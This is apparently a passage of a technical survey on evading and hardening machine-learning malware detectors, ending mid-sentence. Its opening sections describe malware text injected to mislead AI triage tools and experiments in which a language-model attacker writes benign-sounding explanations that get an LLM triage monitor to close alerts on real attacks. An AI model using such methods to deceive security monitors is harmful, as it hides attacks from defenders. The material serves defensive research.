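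A macOS backdoor called Gaslight also contained text aimed at AI triage tools. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that SentinelLabs researchers linked the backdoor to North Korea. *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the text is meant to make the analysis show errors. By October such methods had a general name, "AI-analysis evasion", which *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) applies to any attempt to obstruct or defeat automated AI analysis.

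These cases show that malware authors are trying the idea, but not how often it works. BugsToday recommends sending refused files for further examination and never treating a refusal as approval. This is possible because the system can detect that it has no verdict, as it can when a parser reports an error.

### How many attacks does triage lose?

Canale measured triage in a simulated company with 200 employees. Simpler detectors combined signals from the company's logs into alerts, and a language model then decided which alerts to close. For each alert, the model received at most 25 of the recorded events, with long entries cut to 400 characters, and some background on the people and machines involved.

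This selection had already removed important evidence. Of 114 alerts, 65 were genuine, but for six of those the model's input contained no events from the attack.

The earlier detectors had found 39 of the 73 attacks in the simulation. The next table counts an attack as lost if the model closed every alert about it:

| Triage | Detected attacks lost (of 39) | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.7 |
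| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 17 (44%) | 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 | 12 (31%) | 3.3 |
| Flash-lite, with limits on closing alerts | 11 (28%) | 7.3 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, which would save analysts a lot of work. But that figure doesn't show that they also removed about a third or more of the detected attacks, even though nobody had yet written anything to mislead them.

Canale then added fixed instructions to the text that attackers controlled, including orders to ignore earlier instructions or classify the activity as benign. With these instructions, Flash-lite closed one extra case but kept open three it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed no extra cases. About 10% of verdicts changed between paired runs anyway, so the instructions had no clear effect.

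A more flexible attacker did better. Canale had another language model write text for the same fields, check whether triage closed the case, and try again if it didn't. Without any added text, Flash-lite had closed 19 of the 46 cases. The attacker got it to close 22% of the remaining 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 had closed four of 28 cases without added text. The attacker got it to close 17% of the other 24 on the first attempt, and up to three more attempts closed no others.

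The successful text usually gave an innocent explanation for the activity, such as authorised maintenance, and contained no instructions. Telling the model to treat everything from the logs as data doesn't prevent this, because a false explanation is data. Removing the text may not be possible either, since the same field can contain evidence that the model needs.

As in the port-scan tests, the attacker saw every verdict, which a real attacker rarely would. The repeated attempts were also conspicuous, because the models classified the case as malicious in more than 80% of them, and a defender could watch for someone making many such attempts.

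### Limiting what the model may decide

The limits in the last row of the table let the model close an alert only if it reported at least 90% confidence and the earlier detectors had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. Canale later built a system that applied the risk limit first, so the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts. The system also used better rules and linked related alerts. In three simulations, its detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

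In three new simulations, however, it missed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision, so the perfect result was partly luck. The flexible attacker tried to hide seven attacks from the complete system and failed each time. It twice got Gemini 4 to close an alert, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven attacks are too few to show that the system is safe.

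The confidence limit is also useful only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Canale trained several versions of a smaller model that reported 90% confidence in every answer, so the limit never stopped them. One of these versions failed on 15 of the same 25 attacks.

Even a perfect triage model would have missed many attacks. The complete system with Gemini 4 found 113 of the 128 attacks of the types that Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of the 81 attacks of other types. No detector earlier in the system had raised an alert about the remaining 67, so they never reached the language model.

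## When does retraining help, and when are the features at fault?

The most common response to evasion is adversarial training. The defender attacks their own classifier, adds the evasive samples to the training data, labeled as malicious, and retrains it. In the earlier examples, retraining almost stopped one attack on PhishLang, the phishing detector, but was much less reliable against PhantomCall.

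One round is often not enough, because an attacker can simply attack the new classifier. Tong and colleagues therefore repeat the process. In each round they attack the malicious training samples, add any new evasive ones and retrain. They stop when the attack finds nothing new or after a fixed number of rounds. The ideal result is the classifier g that achieves

min over g of the average over training files of [ max over allowed changes δ of loss(g(x + δ), y) ]

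where y is the correct label and the loss is high when g is wrong. The maximum represents the attacker, who picks the most damaging change, and the minimum represents the defender, who picks the classifier that suffers least from it. The defender has to decide which changes δ to allow, and much of the evidence below concerns that decision.

### Two kinds of evasive file

Retraining can fail even when the defender does it correctly. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) explains why by separating two kinds of evasion. In blind-spot evasion, the altered file has a feature vector unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier happens to label it benign. Retraining with a few labelled examples can correct this. In mimicry evasion, the altered file has the same feature values as benign files. Retraining can't help because a classifier that flags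 the altered file must also flag the benign ones.

They express this as a sum. Let E be the error rate of the best classifier before the attack, E′ the error rate of that same classifier on attacked data, and E″ the error rate of the best possible classifier for the attacked data. Then

E′ − E = (E″ − E) + (E′ − E″)

The first bracket is the damage due to the features, and the second is the damage that retraining could repair. Suppose an attack raises a classifier's error rate from 2% to 30%, and the best classifier for the attacked data would have an error rate of 12%. The features account for 10 of the 28 points of damage, and retraining could repair the other 18.

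### A limit on every classifier

The features' share of the damage depends on how much the attacked and benign feature vectors overlap. One measure of this is the total variation distance. Take any set A of feature vectors, and compare the share of attacked files whose vectors fall in A with the share of benign files whose vectors do. The total variation distance is the largest gap between these shares that any choice of A can produce:

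TV = max over all sets A of |P(A) − B(A)|

where P describes the attacked malicious files and B the benign ones. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

A classifier with a fixed threshold flags all the vectors in some set A. Its true-positive rate on the attacked files is P(A), and its false-positive rate is B(A). No set produces a gap larger than TV, so

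true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI agents, gives the same bound for any detector that uses only a representation φ of what it monitors. If the distance is 0.05 and the operator accepts 1% false positives, the detector can catch at most 6% of the attacked files. Retraining only changes the set A, so it can't raise this limit, and the defender would need different features.

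The detection rate a detector can actually achieve may be much lower than the limit. Suppose 20% of benign files and 25% of attacked files have one feature vector, and all the others share a second one. The distance is 0.05. To stay at 1% false positives, the detector can flag only one in 20 of the files with the first vector, which catches 1.25% of the attacked files. If instead 5% of attacked files had a vector that no benign file has, the distance would still be 0.05, but the detector could catch all of those files without any false positives. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026), a paper on data privacy, works out a case in which the limit is 10.1% detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the best possible test achieves about 0.2%.

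After Aghakhani and colleagues removed file size and similar clues, their fully encrypted programs came close to the extreme case of zero distance.

### Were the Flash features at fault?

Maiorca and colleagues concluded that their own features were vulnerable in this way. They built a detector for Flash files, which once provided much of the animation and video on web pages. They trained and tested it on 2,209 malicious and 4,426 benign files. The detector counted structural elements, such as frames and fonts, and calls to Flash's built-in functions. They kept the 50 most useful counts and capped each at 10. The simulated attacker could add content but not remove any. The researchers computed the attack on feature vectors, though they also built a few working files by hand.

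At a false-positive rate of 5%, 100 additions got all the malware past every version of one type of classifier, a support vector machine. A random forest still caught 40%, but that attack was calculated on a different classifier, so a direct attack might have done better. Adding 3,000 attacked samples to the training data improved detection only slightly.

To find out why, the team estimated how far the attack had pushed malicious files towards benign ones. They used a related measure of overlap, which gives an upper limit on the error rate of the best possible classifier. An attack with 100 additions raised this limit by 7.6 percentage points against the original classifier and by 13.1 points against the retrained one. The retrained classifier forced the attack to imitate benign files more closely, and the attack was able to do so.

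That supports the diagnosis, but not as strongly as the paper suggests. Complete overlap would put the limit at 50%, so a rise of 13 points leaves room for a better classifier. The estimate also assumes that both groups of files follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. Retraining did little harm to ordinary detection, which the team attributes to the attacked samples still being "considerably different" from benign files. If the two had been indistinguishable, labelling 3,000 attacked samples malicious should have caused many false alarms. The team describes only one round of retraining, and more rounds might have removed some of the remaining blind spots.

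The retrained classifiers did better on new malware that wasn't designed to evade them. With training files from before 2016 and test malware from 2016, retraining raised one support vector machine's detection rate from 69.5% to 85.1%.

### Can cheap attacks stand in for real ones?

Adversarial training needs many evasive samples, and altering feature vectors is much faster than altering and testing real files. Tong and colleagues examined whether a classifier trained on altered feature vectors resists attacks that alter real files. For the real attack, they used the trial-and-error search that Xu and colleagues had used on PDFs.

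They tested four detectors. SL2013 uses 6,087 structural paths as features, and Xu and colleagues had called it Hidost. In this study, Hidost is a later version that merges similar paths into 961 features. The other two detectors were copies of PDFRate with 135 features, one using the numerical values and the other recording only whether each value was zero.

For the real attack, 40 malicious PDFs were enough for retraining. The table gives the share of 100 other malicious PDFs for which the search then failed to find an evasive version:

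| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on real attacks | Retrained on feature-space attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100% | not needed | 100% |

(Xu and colleagues had reported a success rate of 100% against SL2013, which would be 0% in this table. Tong and colleagues traced the difference to a fault in the attack software, which had tested the classifier on the wrong feature vectors.)

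The low-compute attacks were a good substitute when retraining PDFRate, but a poor one for the two detectors that use structural paths. The high figures in the third column also show that the features did not cause the original failures. With the same 6,087 features, SL2013 went from stopping 16% of the attacks to stopping 96%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary files. However, the search could still find many evasive files after the early rounds of retraining, and it began to fail regularly only after about six rounds.

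The last row shows how much the choice of features can matter. Replacing PDFRate's numeric feature values with yes-or-no values stopped this attack completely, without retraining.

### Features that the attacker has to keep

Tong and colleagues suspected that the feature-space attacks failed because they ignored what malware needs to work. Such an attack may "evade" SL2013 by deleting the path to the malicious script, which leaves a harmless document. The researchers therefore looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without disabling the malware.

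The team identified the conserved features by experiment. Software deleted each object from a malicious PDF in turn and ran the result in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour stopped, the software replaced the object with one from a benign file and ran the PDF again. It listed the corresponding feature as conserved only if the behaviour stopped both times. Different PDFs produced different lists, so the team combined the lists and dropped features that were unnecessary in most files.

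This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. Most concern JavaScript or actions that run when the document opens, but one of SL2013's is the path to the document's pages, which benign PDFs need as well. Conserved features are therefore not simply the ones that best separate malicious from benign files. When a standard statistical method chose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. The method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones.

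A classifier that used only the eight conserved features resisted the search every time. But on ordinary files it missed 11% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 4%, which is far too high for practical use.

If attackers really can't change the eight features, this classifier would still catch 89% of their files at 4% false positives. The total variation distance therefore can't fall below 0.85, whatever attackers do to the other 6,079 features. There is then always a usable difference for retraining to find, although the bound doesn't guarantee that it is usable at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

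The team kept all the features but forbade the simulated attacker from changing the conserved ones. With this rule, retraining on feature-space attacks raised SL2013's resistance from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. Using only the features that mention JavaScript, as an expert might, worked better for SL2013 (100%) but much worse for Hidost (53%).

### When the attacker switches methods

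The classifiers retrained on real attacks had learned to resist one particular search, and they often failed when Tong and colleagues tried five other attacks. In most cases, one of these attacks, which used a neural network to choose features to add, evaded them every time. It never evaded the classifiers retrained with conserved features. Once the team had ruled out changes that would break the malware, the feature-space attacks seem to have covered more of the remaining possible changes than the real search did.

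Two of the attacks also undermined the conserved features. One placed malicious scripts in structural paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't record. The other wrote keywords in an encoding that PDF readers accept but the copy of PDFRate didn't recognise, so the feature that should have recorded the script was zero even though the script was still in the file. A classifier using only conserved features detected none of these files. A feature is conserved only if the extractor measures it correctly. The yes-or-no version of PDFRate retrained with conserved features still stopped 98% of these attacks, apparently because it had also learned to use other evidence.

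Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, studied a classifier from a widely used commercial antivirus product that reads sandbox reports, which list the files, registry keys, commands and system functions that a program used. The team trained an attacker program by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it evaded detection. The attacker edited the reports, not the programs, but it could make only edits that a working program could produce. It could add entries of any kind and replace most kinds, for example by using a different file name, but it couldn't remove entries or replace the names of system functions.

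After 15 rounds of attack and retraining, the team trained a new attacker from scratch and tested it on reports that the classifier hadn't seen:

| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 edits | Attack success, up to 2,000 edits | Accuracy on ordinary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Unrestricted gradient-based attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Attacks limited to feasible edits | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

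An average report had about 1,000 entries, so these limits are generous. Retraining on the unrestricted attacks did almost nothing to improve the classifier, presumably because most of the reports could never come from a real program. After retraining, a version of the classifier that also identified malware families relied most on the names of system functions. These were the only entries the attacker couldn't replace, so the classifier had come to rely on something like conserved features without anyone listing them.

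The near-perfect result applies to the edits the team allowed. The malware also came from only three families, chosen because they work without an internet connection. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that the classifier's resistance can be determined from the success of the best possible attacker, but they measured that of the attacker they had trained, which may not be the best.

A 2023 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues found that realistic attacks can be much more effective for retraining when feature vectors don't translate easily into real objects. The results for SL2013 and Hidost agree. The numerical version of PDFRate fits less well, since retraining on feature-space attacks protected it against the real search at least as well as retraining on the search itself. Building a real file for every training example may therefore be unnecessary, because the classifiers in both studies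 gained a lot from simulated attacks that only respected the limits on real ones.

### Changes that the defender didn't expect

*REPLICANT* compares two such attacks on seven Android detectors. Both insert pieces of code from benign apps into malware, as Pierazzi and colleagues did, and the researchers calculated the effect of each piece on the features. One attack is the earlier method, which always picks the piece that lowers the score most. The other, REPLICANT, learns by reinforcement and tries many different combinations along the way. The researchers retrained the detectors for 15 rounds on one attack or the other, then tested them against both with full knowledge of the classifier:

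| Retrained on | Success of REPLICANT | Success of the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The earlier attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, training on the more varied attack gave better protection, even against the other attack, but some weak spots remained. One detector retrained on REPLICANT still let through 51.2% of the malware altered by the earlier method.

In another test, the researchers retrained the detectors using only half of the available pieces of code. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half and 91.3% of the time when it could use all the pieces.

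The features probably weren't at fault here, because detectors with the same features had held REPLICANT to 9.9% when the defender trained with the full set. Most of the new evasive apps must therefore have fallen into blind spots, which further retraining could repair once the defender knew about the new pieces. But an attacker could take code from millions of benign apps, and a defender can't train on all of it in advance.

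Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found a similar problem when the attacks differed in kind. They studied a detector that converts Windows programs into images and updates itself each month using 500 newly labelled files, so that it keeps up with changes in malware. One attack slightly altered the values of the pixels, without producing a program. The other was MalGuise, which alters real programs. The table gives averages over five months and three false-positive rates between 0.5% and 2%:

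| Retrained on | Success of pixel attack | Success of MalGuise | Malware detected without an attack | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Pixel attack, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Detectors protected against one attack had little or no protection against the other. The fall from 12.9% to 10.2% in the second row is much smaller than the variation between months, and other versions of the same training made MalGuise slightly more successful. The pixel attack would be a misleading test for this detector. It makes the original version look defenceless, although a real attack succeeded only about one time in eight. It would also lead a defender to choose the version in the second row, which lowers ordinary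 detection by 13 points with no clear benefit against real programs.

The attack figures come from malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught beforehand, and the smallest monthly sample was 54 files. This malware was the easiest to detect, so MalGuise might succeed more often on the rest of the malware.

The success rates of the two kinds of attack can even move in opposite directions. *Q-MALDetect* (El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that turns Linux programs into images and classifies them with a neural network that includes a simulated quantum circuit. The strongest feature-space attack succeeded 78.7% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the strongest attack that produced rebuilt programs, which it did by inserting instructions that do nothing.

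The team then added an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs each image, which tends to remove small disturbances. This lowered the feature-space figure to 50.7% but raised the figure for the real attack to 39.7%. The classifier had come to rely more on the part of the file containing the program's code, where the real attack makes its insertions. A defender who tested only the feature-space attack would have adopted a defence that made the detector easier to evade in practice. However, the rise is fairly small, and the test used only 100 malicious files.

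Retraining on both kinds of attack worked better, lowering the two figures to 34.0% and 9.0%. El Maouaki and colleagues didn't report how many false alarms the retrained detector caused, and they measured the original detector's accuracy on its training files, so the study doesn't show how well either version handles ordinary software.

### What retraining costs

A classifier trained to detect malware disguised as benign software may also flag benign software. An overall score can obscure this problem. After feature-space retraining, Hidost still ranked a random malicious PDF above a random benign one more than 99% of the time, but it caught noticeably less malware at false-positive rates below 1%, the rates that matter to an operator. Forbidding changes to conserved features removed much of this loss for SL2013 and the yes-or-no version of PDFRate.

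In *REPLICANT*, retraining lowered the average F1 score on ordinary apps from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month. The change ranged from a gain of less than a point for one neural network to a loss of about 18 points for Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin. Over three years the retrained detectors averaged 29.5, slightly better than the originals' 26.7, but both scores are so low that neither set would be much use by then.

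Li and colleagues found the worst loss, where training on MalGuise with both old and new files cut ordinary detection from 70.3% to 31.3%. This may be partly because they replaced the old malware with its altered versions, whereas Tong and colleagues added altered versions and kept the originals.

The most realistic training can also require too much computation to be practical. In the last row of the table above, an update took almost 77 times as long as normal, with nearly all of that time spent attacking the older programs. For the antivirus classifier, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimated that one full training run would take about seven years if they altered real programs and ran each one in a sandbox, whereas editing the reports took 45 hours.

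A defender also has to keep retraining as software changes. *REPLICANT* updated its retrained detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps. This raised the three-year F1 score from 29.5 to 47.9, but the attack's success rate also rose, from 0.1% to 19.4%. When each monthly update also included newly attacked samples, the F1 score was 49.0 and the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time. All of these success rates are for an attacker who learned to evade the original detector and never adapted to the updates, so a persistent attacker could expect much higher rates.

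## Can a detector be built so that some changes never help the attacker?

Adversarial training mainly protects a classifier against the attacks the defender simulated. A defender can instead restrict the form of the classifier so that a class of changes can never lower its score. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) proposed this for malware because many features are easy to change in only one direction. An attacker can easily make a program import an extra library or open an extra file, but removing a library that the malicious code uses may break the program.

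### Why adding content can't lower the score

Suppose an attacker can only add content to a file z, which turns it into z′. Call the features monotone if an addition never lowers any of them, and call the classifier g monotone if its score never falls when a feature value rises. Then

φ(z) ≤ φ(z′), because the features are monotone

g(φ(z)) ≤ g(φ(z′)), because the classifier is monotone

where ≤ between two vectors means that no entry on the left is larger than the matching entry on the right. If the detector flagged z, then z′ scores at least as high and the detector flags it too. This holds however much the attacker adds, and even if the attacker knows every detail of the classifier.

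A linear classifier is monotone if it has no negative weights. For decision trees, the training software can reject any split that would give a lower score to a higher feature value.

The features are harder to get right, because many common ones fall when someone adds content:

- *Ratios.* If a byte value makes up 10% of a file and the attacker doubles the file's length with other bytes, its share falls to 5%. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* notes that the EMBER features include histograms with this weakness.
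- *Entropy.* Random-looking data have an entropy of nearly 8 bits per byte. Adding an equal number of zeros lowers the average to about 5. (The average multiplied by the length can only rise, so a designer could use that instead.)
- *Hashed bins.* Feature hashing squeezes an unlimited list of names into a fixed number of bins. A common version adds 1 to a bin for some names and subtracts 1 for others, so an added name can lower a bin.
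- *Sequences.* If a program calls function A and then B, the pair AB may be a feature. A harmless call between the two removes it.

Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of features by hand and kept eight, at least in part. The features they dropped included entropies, sequences of Windows calls and the internet addresses a program contacts. They also rewrote some features to make them monotone. For example, an attacker can easily switch packers, which lowers one feature and raises another, so they replaced the separate packer features with one that covers any packer. They likewise merged the features for two ways of importing the same library.

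### What the restriction costs

A monotone classifier can't lower a program's maliciousness score because of a feature that an attacker could add. If a backup program has every feature of some piece of ransomware, plus a help menu and a print function, it must score at least as high as the ransomware. The detector therefore can't flag the ransomware without also flagging the backup program.

The classifier can still use evidence that a file is benign if an attacker can't forge it. Incer and colleagues used digital signatures from trusted companies, recording a 1 when the signature was missing. An attacker can remove a signature, which raises the feature to 1, but presumably can't obtain one from Microsoft.

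They compared the monotone classifier with an ordinary one on 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. At each of five dates, they trained on earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The ordinary classifier, which used all the features, caught 74.6% of the malware on average, at a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The monotone classifier caught 61.9% at 1.0%. They didn't attack either classifier, so the claim of robustness rests on the proof and on their judgement of what attackers can easily change.

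The guarantee also doesn't cover malware that the detector misses in its original form. The monotone classifier trained in March 2013 caught 57% of malware at that time, but only 44% in June 2014, by which time its false-positive rate had risen from 1.0% to 4.6%.

A detector can recover much of the detection rate lost by requiring monotonicity if it flags a file whenever either an ordinary or a monotone classifier does. In one combination, the monotone classifier caught 56% of the malware and the ordinary one 69%. Together they caught 73%, with 1.1% false positives. An attacker limited to the changes that the researchers allowed can't hide the 56%, but might be able to hide the other 17%. The guaranteed share is lower than the monotone classifier could achieve alone, because the two classifiers must share one allowance of false positives.

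Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus software in late 2018. Its monotone classifiers detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both. According to Microsoft, one of the monotone classifiers blocks malware on about 200,000 devices a month where nothing else caught it. The monotone classifiers ignore digital certificates because some attackers had obtained them by impersonating real businesses. Incer and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting only well-known signers with a clean record, but an attacker with a stolen signing key would still defeat their feature.

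The same idea can apply to programs as they run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes classifiers whose maliciousness score never falls as a program's log grows, so adding harmless calls, as Tarallo does, can't lower it. This also suits detection on a user's machine, where the software has to judge an unfinished log, because later entries can't reverse an alarm.

### Android apps as bags of features

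*More Is Never Less* tries to reduce the drawbacks of monotonicity by changing how the classifier combines features. It uses Drebin's extractor, which records the set of permissions, functions, web addresses and other strings in an Android app. The set doesn't show which code uses which permission, or which functions call each other, so a harmless function copied from another app counts as much as one the app relies on. The paper calls this difference between the app and its features the representation gap.

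Most classifiers that use such a set add up a contribution from each feature. If two suspicious features contribute 2.0 and 1.5, an attacker can outweigh them by adding ten harmless ones that contribute −0.5 each. The paper replaces the sum with multiple-instance learning, which treats the app as a bag of separate items and assumes that one malicious item makes the whole bag malicious.

The resulting detector, MalSets, first uses a general text encoder from OpenAI to turn each string s into 3,072 numbers. A small neural network reduces these to 200 values, a₁(s) to a₂₀₀(s). For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the highest value found among the app's strings:

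rⱼ = max over all strings s in the app of aⱼ(s)

The score is a constant plus a weighted sum of these maxima, with no negative weights. Adding a string can raise a maximum but never lower it, so it can't lower the score. The network that produces the 200 values doesn't have to be monotone, because it processes each string separately and an added string can't change the values of the others.

MalConv also keeps only the highest values, but its final layers can treat a high value as a sign of benign software. The non-negative weights in MalSets prevent this. Without them, the strongest attack in the study still succeeded 96.5% of the time.

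The text encoder also lets the detector read every string in an app. Detectors usually keep a fixed list of strings chosen during training, often 10,000 of them, and ignore the rest. In the test period, only 27% of a typical app's strings were on such a list. This particularly harms a monotone classifier, which cannot separate a malicious app from a benign one that has all the malicious app's listed features. The paper reports such an overlap for 32% of malware with the fixed list, but only 3% when the detector reads every string.

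The researchers used 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained on apps from 2021, updated each detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured F1 scores from July 2022 to December 2024:

| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotone version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
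| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

About 9.5% of the test apps were malware, so flagging every app would give an F1 score of about 17. The monotone DeepDrebin scored lower than that. MalSets scored 38.4, higher than ten of the 12 earlier detectors in the comparison, most of which have no monotonicity guarantee, but the best of the 12 scored 43.6. Monotonicity reduced MalSets' score by only a slightly smaller proportion than it reduced the linear detector's, so much of MalSets' advantage over that detector comes from scoring higher before the constraint was added. A score of 38.4 is still low. It could mean that the detector catches 38% of the malware and that 62% of its alarms are false.

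Five attacks, each inserting as many as 100 pieces of code from benign apps, never got a detected app past any of the monotone detectors. This was certain in advance, because the attacks could only add features and the researchers calculated the effects without building the modified apps. The result confirms that the software matches the proof, but it isn't independent evidence about real attackers.

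Whether the guarantee is worth losing almost ten points of F1 depends on how much attacks hurt the ordinary version. Its F1 score fell from 48.1 to 2.3 when the strongest attack altered all the malware that version had detected and none of the altered apps entered the monthly updates. The score recovered to 36.7 when altered apps entered the updates with correct labels, or to 30.3 if the attacker pushed each app further past the threshold. MalSets stayed at 38.4 throughout. An operator who can label altered malware quickly therefore gains much less from monotonicity than one who can't.

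The attacks in these tests couldn't remove or rename anything. Renaming a component deletes one string and adds another, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who corrupts the training data by adding suspicious features to benign apps.

### From additions to substitutions

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* extends the theory to any set M of changes an attacker can make. It calls a detector robust if no sequence of changes from M can turn a flagged program into an unflagged one. The paper argues that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features.

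Let v(z) be 1 if a robust detector flags z and 0 if it doesn't. No change in M can turn v from 1 to 0, so v is a monotone feature, and the rule "flag the program if v is 1" is a monotone classifier. (The paper's own proof uses the score instead of the verdict, which requires a stronger assumption because a robust detector's score could fall and still stay above the threshold.) Designers therefore lose nothing in principle by considering only monotone classifiers, but the result gives no method for finding the right features.

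The paper's ERDALT framework tries to learn these features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace one Windows function with another that does the same job. The first function's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1, so the individual counts aren't monotone, but their sum doesn't change. ERDALT automatically finds such combinations, which Incer and colleagues had merged by hand.

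For each example attack, it calculates the change in the features, δ = φ(T(z)) − φ(z). It then trains a linear layer L, which forms weighted sums of the features, so that no entry of L(δ) is negative. A monotone neural network classifies the result. If an attacker makes n changes in a row,

L(φ(z′)) − L(φ(z)) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

so the score can't fall. The proof requires a finite list of possible δs, all of them known during training. Histograms don't fit this well, because the same added bytes change a small file's proportions more than a large file's. The paper therefore calls ERDALT empirically robust, not certified.

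The researchers trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs and tested them on malware from 550 other families. The defences in the second group of rows below also learned from 1,033 altered programs. To measure robustness, the researchers ran eight attacks on 200 detected malicious programs, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. AUC is the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one:

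| Features and classifier | AUC | Programs that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER, ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER, monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| 40 hand-picked features, monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked features, random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| EMBER, ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER, ERDALT and adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
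| EMBER without features that the example attacks lowered, monotone trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| The same reduced features, ordinary boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| The same reduced features, random forest | 95.2% | 100% |

A monotone network using all the EMBER features resisted fewer attacks than an ordinary network. Making the classifier monotone does not help if an attacker can lower the feature values by adding content.

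The simplest defence, an ordinary random forest trained only on features that no example attack had lowered, also did better than ERDALT on both measures. But its 100% score depends on these particular attacks, because a random forest can still treat a higher value as a sign of benign software. With only 200 programs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true evasion rate of about 1.5%. Replacing ordinary boosted trees with monotone ones, which have a guarantee against the known changes, lowered the AUC from 93.8% to 86.7%.

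### Voting on damaged copies of a file

Randomised smoothing protects against a limited number of edits, rather than particular kinds of edit. *RS-Del* (2023) applies it to classifiers that read raw bytes. The detector makes many copies of a file, randomly deletes most of the bytes from each, classifies the copies and takes a majority vote.

Let p be the probability of deleting each byte, and μ the share of copies that the classifier calls malicious. Suppose an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces r bytes. If the random deletions happen to remove every byte involved, a copy of the altered file is identical to a copy of the original. This happens with probability p^r, so the attack can change μ by at most 1 − p^r. The file keeps its malicious verdict as long as

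μ − (1 − p^r) > 1/2

With p = 0.99 and μ = 0.95, no combination of up to 59 edits can change the verdict, and this guarantee is the file's certificate. In practice, the detector can classify only a limited number of copies, so it must estimate μ, and the certificate holds with a stated level of confidence.

*RS-Del* compares this method with an older one that hides bytes without removing them. The older method's certificate covers only replacements, which is a serious gap for programs. Inserting one byte near the beginning shifts every later byte, so a position-by-position comparison counts nearly the whole file as changed.

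A limit of 59 edits would just cover the earlier attack that changed 58 bytes of a program's header, but not one that appends 10 KB or one that repacks the program, which may change nearly all of it. To certify 10,000 edits, the detector would have to delete at least 99.993% of the bytes, even if every copy received the same verdict. A program of a million bytes would shrink to about 69 bytes on average, too few for any classifier to judge reliably.

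Small limits on changes make more sense for images, where a person would notice a large change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out that nobody looks at a program's bytes, so malware loses little value when its author changes many of them. A file outside the certified limit may still be detected, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

A small limit on an attacker's changes can be more useful when the changes are measured in a different unit. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) measures changes to the tree of objects in a PDF and trains classifiers with verified robustness to small changes in that tree. The limit is deliberately small because earlier attempts to harden PDF classifiers had greatly increased false alarms. The paper reports that its classifiers are also harder to evade with larger changes, although the proof doesn't cover those.

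In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) smooth a classifier by removing features and adding noise to them. Their certificate covers a certain distance in feature space. The first theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues extends it to any real file whose features stay within that distance. But one piece of copied code can change many features at once, so a single easy edit might take a program outside the certified region.

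### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Designers often discard redundant features to make a classifier faster, but this can also make the classifier easier to evade. Suppose a spam filter tracks 20 equally suspicious words and flags any message that contains more than half of them. A spammer whose message contains all 20 has to disguise ten. If the designer keeps only four of the words because the others add no accuracy, the spammer has to disguise only two.

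Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, proposed choosing the set of features that maximises

G + λS

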